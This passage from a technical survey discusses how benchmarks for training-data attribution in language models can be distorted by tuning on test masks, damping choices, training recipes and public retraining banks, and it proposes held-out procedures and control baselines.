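The settings also interact. Park and colleagues found that the LDS of TRAK can fall when it compresses the gradients less, which was puzzling because less compression preserves more information. Wang and colleagues trace this to damping. TRAK did poorly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS. Varying only the projection size would have wrongly suggested that less compression makes TRAK worse.

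Benchmark studies mostly keep the settings from each method's original paper. If developers tune a new method on the benchmark but leave the other methods at their original settings, the new method could score higher through tuning alone.

The choice of readout can matter as much as anything in the table. In *MathaMAGICal*, measuring effects in loss and in the logarithm of the loss gave opposite answers about which training windows mattered most. Published tests rarely compare several readouts on the same removals, so there is little evidence on how much the choice of readout usually changes a score.

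All this shows what tuning could do, but not that it has distorted published rankings. Some choices are documented as having depended on the test results. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* chose its estimator's settings by how well the estimator agreed with the retrained curves. For one 86M window, Lee and colleagues calculated each family's lift from only the six of eight queries for which MAGIC had predicted retraining significantly better than chance. This restriction is sensible for interpreting the scores, but an LDS averaged over the same six queries would be too high. No published study appears to measure how much of the ranking of estimators comes from tuning on the evaluation masks.

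### Luck on the test masks

Suppose an estimator has no predictive value and its developer tries 20 settings on 50 masks. Each setting's correlation with the retraining results would vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the highest of 20 independent correlations would average 0.27. With 12 masks, the number per seed in the full-run test of *MathaMAGICal*, it would average 0.56. The gain from picking the best setting would usually be smaller in practice, because neighbouring settings give similar predictions and averaging over queries cancels some of the chance variation.

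One way to analyse shared masks, described earlier, is to fit the readouts to the predicted effects of all ten windows at once, with one weight per window. Even if all ten predictions are worthless, a fit to 50 masks will explain about 10/49 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The evaluator therefore has to fit the weights on one set of masks and compute the score on another.

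Estimators also increasingly include parts that are fitted to data. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) learn how much weight to give each of a network's parameters, without labelled examples. Such fitting doesn't harm a benchmark if it never uses the retrained readouts. An estimator with many weights fitted to those readouts would be close to a datamodel, which can predict the effects of removals well without any information about how training went.

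Settings that do well on separate test masks from the same testbed are better for that testbed, not just lucky. But someone who wants to attribute a large model cannot retrain it hundreds of times to find the right settings. A score obtained with carefully tuned damping therefore shows the method at its best, and a user may get much worse results.

Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose damping without retraining. Let $\nabla f$ be the query's gradient and $\mathbf{F}$ the average outer product of the training gradients, which replaces the Hessian. For damping $\lambda$, they compute

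$$\xi_\lambda=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=\nabla f^{\top}(\mathbf{F}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-k}\,\mathbf{F}\,\nabla f$$

$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the rule selects the $\lambda$ that brings its average over queries closest to 0.5. For example, suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and a query's squared gradient in each direction equals the curvature there. Then $\xi$ is 0.20 without damping, 0.50 at $\lambda=0.02$ and 0.96 at $\lambda=0.1$, so the rule selects 0.02. This much damping reduces the influence of the flat direction while barely affecting the steep one.

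In six combinations of dataset, model and projection, the rule generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 because it worked on these testbeds; it does not follow from the theory behind the rule. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, so there was little to gain from tuning it. The rule covers only damping, and nobody seems to have tested it on scores for separate windows.

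### Training recipes that suit the estimator

In the earlier one-parameter example, halving the learning rate cut the error of the unrolled-influence formula from 44% to 12%. An evaluator could therefore make the formula look more accurate just by using a lower learning rate.

MAGIC is the clearest case of a method that places conditions on training. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict it to smooth training routines. They acknowledge that many standard routines are not smooth, but say that a smooth version that differs only slightly can often replace them. They also argue that if training is not smooth, no method that adds up scores can predict the effects of removing data well, so a test on such training would only show all these methods failing.

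That failure is still worth knowing about, because an auditor has to work with the model the developer actually trained and should be told if no additive score can describe its training. A benchmark can include smooth recipes to rank estimators, as long as it also reports how those estimators perform on the ordinary recipe.

The configuration of the four main windows in *MathaMAGICal* had also scored well at 86M. However, the only 86M window that Lee and colleagues list with the main runs' batch size scored 0.08, though its length may partly explain the low score. The scores of 0.99 are therefore good evidence about the branches but weak evidence about the runs that produced the models.

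Changing the training recipe is legitimate if developers would train real models that way. A first check is whether the model still learns. With the usual recipe, an 86M model solved 189 of the 200 test problems. It solved 193 with limits on gradient size, 194 with the Muon optimizer, and none with a much larger constant in Adam.

A second check, suggested here and not drawn from a published protocol, needs no estimator. The evaluator applies the same masks under the ordinary and changed recipes and correlates the two sets of measured effects. If the correlation is 0.3, a perfect prediction of the effects under the changed recipe would correlate at only 0.3 with the effects under the ordinary one.

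### Public retraining banks

Shared banks make exact comparison possible. For EK-FAC on GPT-2, Vary and colleagues followed the same setup as an earlier result and came within 0.004 of it, while the *Bergson* comparison used a different protocol and got a score about 0.2 lower. If two methods are tested on a shared bank, a gap of that size can't come from the masks or the retraining.

A bank also makes tuning easy. Wang and colleagues reused retrained models from the *dattri* library, and their sweep, excluding retraining, took about 100 hours on four graphics processors. They were measuring sensitivity, but a developer could run the same sweep to find the best-scoring settings. The masks and queries in a public bank never change, so each method tuned on the bank fits those masks a little better, and published scores gradually rise. There is no direct evidence yet that this has happened with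 attribution banks.

For some of their tests, Vary and colleagues used one set of seeds for the reference scores and another for the estimates, with the same training subsets and queries for both. This suited their question of how accurately one can measure an LDS with fewer runs, but it would not stop an estimator from being fitted to the subsets. A benchmark of estimators has to divide the training subsets, so that each estimator is scored on subsets it was not fitted to.

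The organisers could publish some masks with their readouts for tuning and keep the other readouts private. Hiding only the readouts may not be enough for a small testbed, since a developer could retrain on the published masks to get them. It is safer for developers to submit a score for every example and window before the organisers choose the test masks. If an estimator predicts the readout for each mask directly, developers would have to submit it as a program. The organisers can reuse the private test set for many rounds, but each reported score reveals a little about it, so they should limit the number of submissions and occasionally replace the masks.

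### A procedure for held-out tests

1. Before computing any test scores, write down the windows, masks, queries, readout and scale. Include the training recipe of the models that the claims are about.
2. Set aside some masks for tuning. Let every estimator try the same number of settings on them, including the older methods and the controls, or use a rule that needs no retraining.
3. Freeze the settings and score the test masks once.
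4. Repeat the test on windows, seeds, optimizers and architectures that played no part in the tuning.
5. Report every configuration, including those that crashed or gave infinite scores, and how many settings each method tried.

For the fixed-run target, only the settings carry over to a new seed. The estimator must compute fresh scores from the new run, because rankings of individual blocks hardly agree between runs.

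The tests in step 4 should include quite different testbeds, because the best checkpoint for MNIST was a poor one for CIFAR-2. Changing the optimizer needs more care, because it can reverse the ranking of AdamW-influence and the SGD formula. A developer always knows which optimizer a run used, so it would be fair to switch a method to the matching formula, but not to retune its damping or projection size on the new test masks.

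Lee and colleagues come close to the last step. They report 86M windows with an LDS from −0.08 to 0.996 and list the recipes that destroyed the model's arithmetic. A reader who saw only the windows with 512 blocks per step would have thought the method almost always worked. Matlin and colleagues also recommend logging the hypothesis, checkpoint, estimator and outcome, though their reason is that others can learn from the negative results.

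### Controls that know when but not what

A time-blind score can measure which data matter but not when they matter. A windowed benchmark also needs controls with the opposite weakness. The simplest is recency, which gives every example in a window the same score and later windows higher scores. Another weights each use of an example by the learning rate at that step. A third multiplies the learning rate by the size of the example's gradient, without checking whether the gradient is related to the query.

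In an invented test, the evaluator removes two groups of documents from each of three windows, and every removal raises the loss:

| Removal | Measured effect | Time-blind | Recency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from window 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| A from window 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 |
| A from window 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 3 | 4 |
| B from window 1 | 2 | 3.67 | 1 | 2 |
| B from window 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 2 | 3 |
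| B from window 3 | 6 | 3.67 | 3 | 6 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

An estimator that scored 0.85 here would easily beat the time-blind control but still do worse than recency, which uses no information about the documents. Recency cannot rank A against B within any one window, so a benchmark should also report the correlation within windows.

The last column multiplies one number for each group (1 for A, 1.5 for B) by one number for each window (1.33, 2 and 4). These products get every rank right, although using them assumes that the same data matter most at every stage. To build this control, an evaluator can find the table of such products closest to the estimator's scores and test it on the same masks. If the control does as well as the full scores, the test gives no evidence that the estimator can identify which data matter at which time. The control should do badly where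 an example helps early in training and hurts later, as the dog did in the linear network.

The size-based controls have no sign, so when some removals raise the loss and others lower it, the evaluator should compare these controls with the absolute values of the effects.

Some controls depend on the testbed. When Lee and colleagues examined windows on fully trained 86M models, web text became more common among the most helpful blocks and worked examples became less common. They attribute this to novelty, because the model had already trained on every arithmetic block in those windows but not on the web blocks. A control that only counts earlier uses of each block would show how much novelty explains.

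Another useful control would be to count how many blocks of each family a mask removes. Each mask in the 152M windows removed 256 blocks, of which 32, give or take five, were worked examples. The researchers released the identities of the removed blocks, so anyone with the corpus could check how much of the LDS of 0.99 comes from these counts.

### Judging attribution by its use

An alternative is to judge attribution by how well it works in practice. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark for language models around three uses:

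- selecting training data, where a model trains on the chosen text and then takes standard tests
- filtering, where the method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones
- factual attribution, where it has to find the training texts that support a fact

Each method supplies only scores, and a common pipeline does the rest, so developers can't gain an advantage through better sampling or training. No method was best at everything. Simpler tools, such as a language model used as a classifier, sometimes matched or beat attribution methods. Results also depended on task design. The attribution methods did much worse when the harmless data included safe replies to toxic prompts, which resemble the unsafe examples.

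For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues limit compute by training for only 200 steps, starting from an early checkpoint and a later one because the most useful data may change. This part of the benchmark comes closest to testing timing, but it tests which data would help next at each checkpoint and cannot check claims about what earlier data did. The benchmark's training sets and leaderboard are public, so developers can tune their methods to it, as they can to a retraining bank.

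Some researchers distrust data selection as a test. In *dattri*, Deng and colleagues left it out of their benchmark, citing a study that had found it problematic, and instead tested how well methods detect wrong labels.

Matlin and colleagues go further than *DATE-LM* and argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data when every method gets the same total compute, including the compute for scores and trial experiments. Suppose one training run takes 100 units of compute and attribution takes another 30. A selection method that needs less compute should then also get 130 units in total, perhaps to train on more text or to try several mixtures. They also want attribution to produce reusable criteria, such as a type of text that helps, and to test these on text that played no part in finding them. If attribution does not beat simple classifiers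 and perplexity filters under those terms, they say, their position fails. They make this argument without new experiments. If the total includes the retraining runs used to choose settings, a heavily tuned method has to beat alternatives that were given the same extra compute.

The main objection to all such tests, which Matlin and colleagues themselves raise, is that a successful decision does not show that the attribution behind it was right. For example, an estimator might indicate that mathematical text has the most effect in the last tenth of training. A developer moves the mathematics there, and the model's mathematics improves. That improvement could also occur if models simply remember best whatever they saw last, in which case it would not be evidence for the estimator's attribution. Moving another kind of text to the end and testing the model on it would help distinguish these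 explanations.

Success also depends on how people use the scores. When Coalson and colleagues deleted the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output, toxicity fell by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the documents cut toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. They got far better results with refined scores and the token penalty described earlier. Matlin and colleagues note that no one yet knows whether a lightweight token classifier would have done as well for the same total compute.

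Even exact attribution scores can lead to bad decisions about training data. The documents that taught a model a skill may add nothing once it has the skill, so giving them more weight in the next stage would be a mistake. When a decision based on attribution turns out badly, Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to find out whether the estimator or the idea about the data was wrong. Retraining is also the only one of these tests that can help an auditor find which stage made the present model biased, because building a better training set for the next model does not reveal this.
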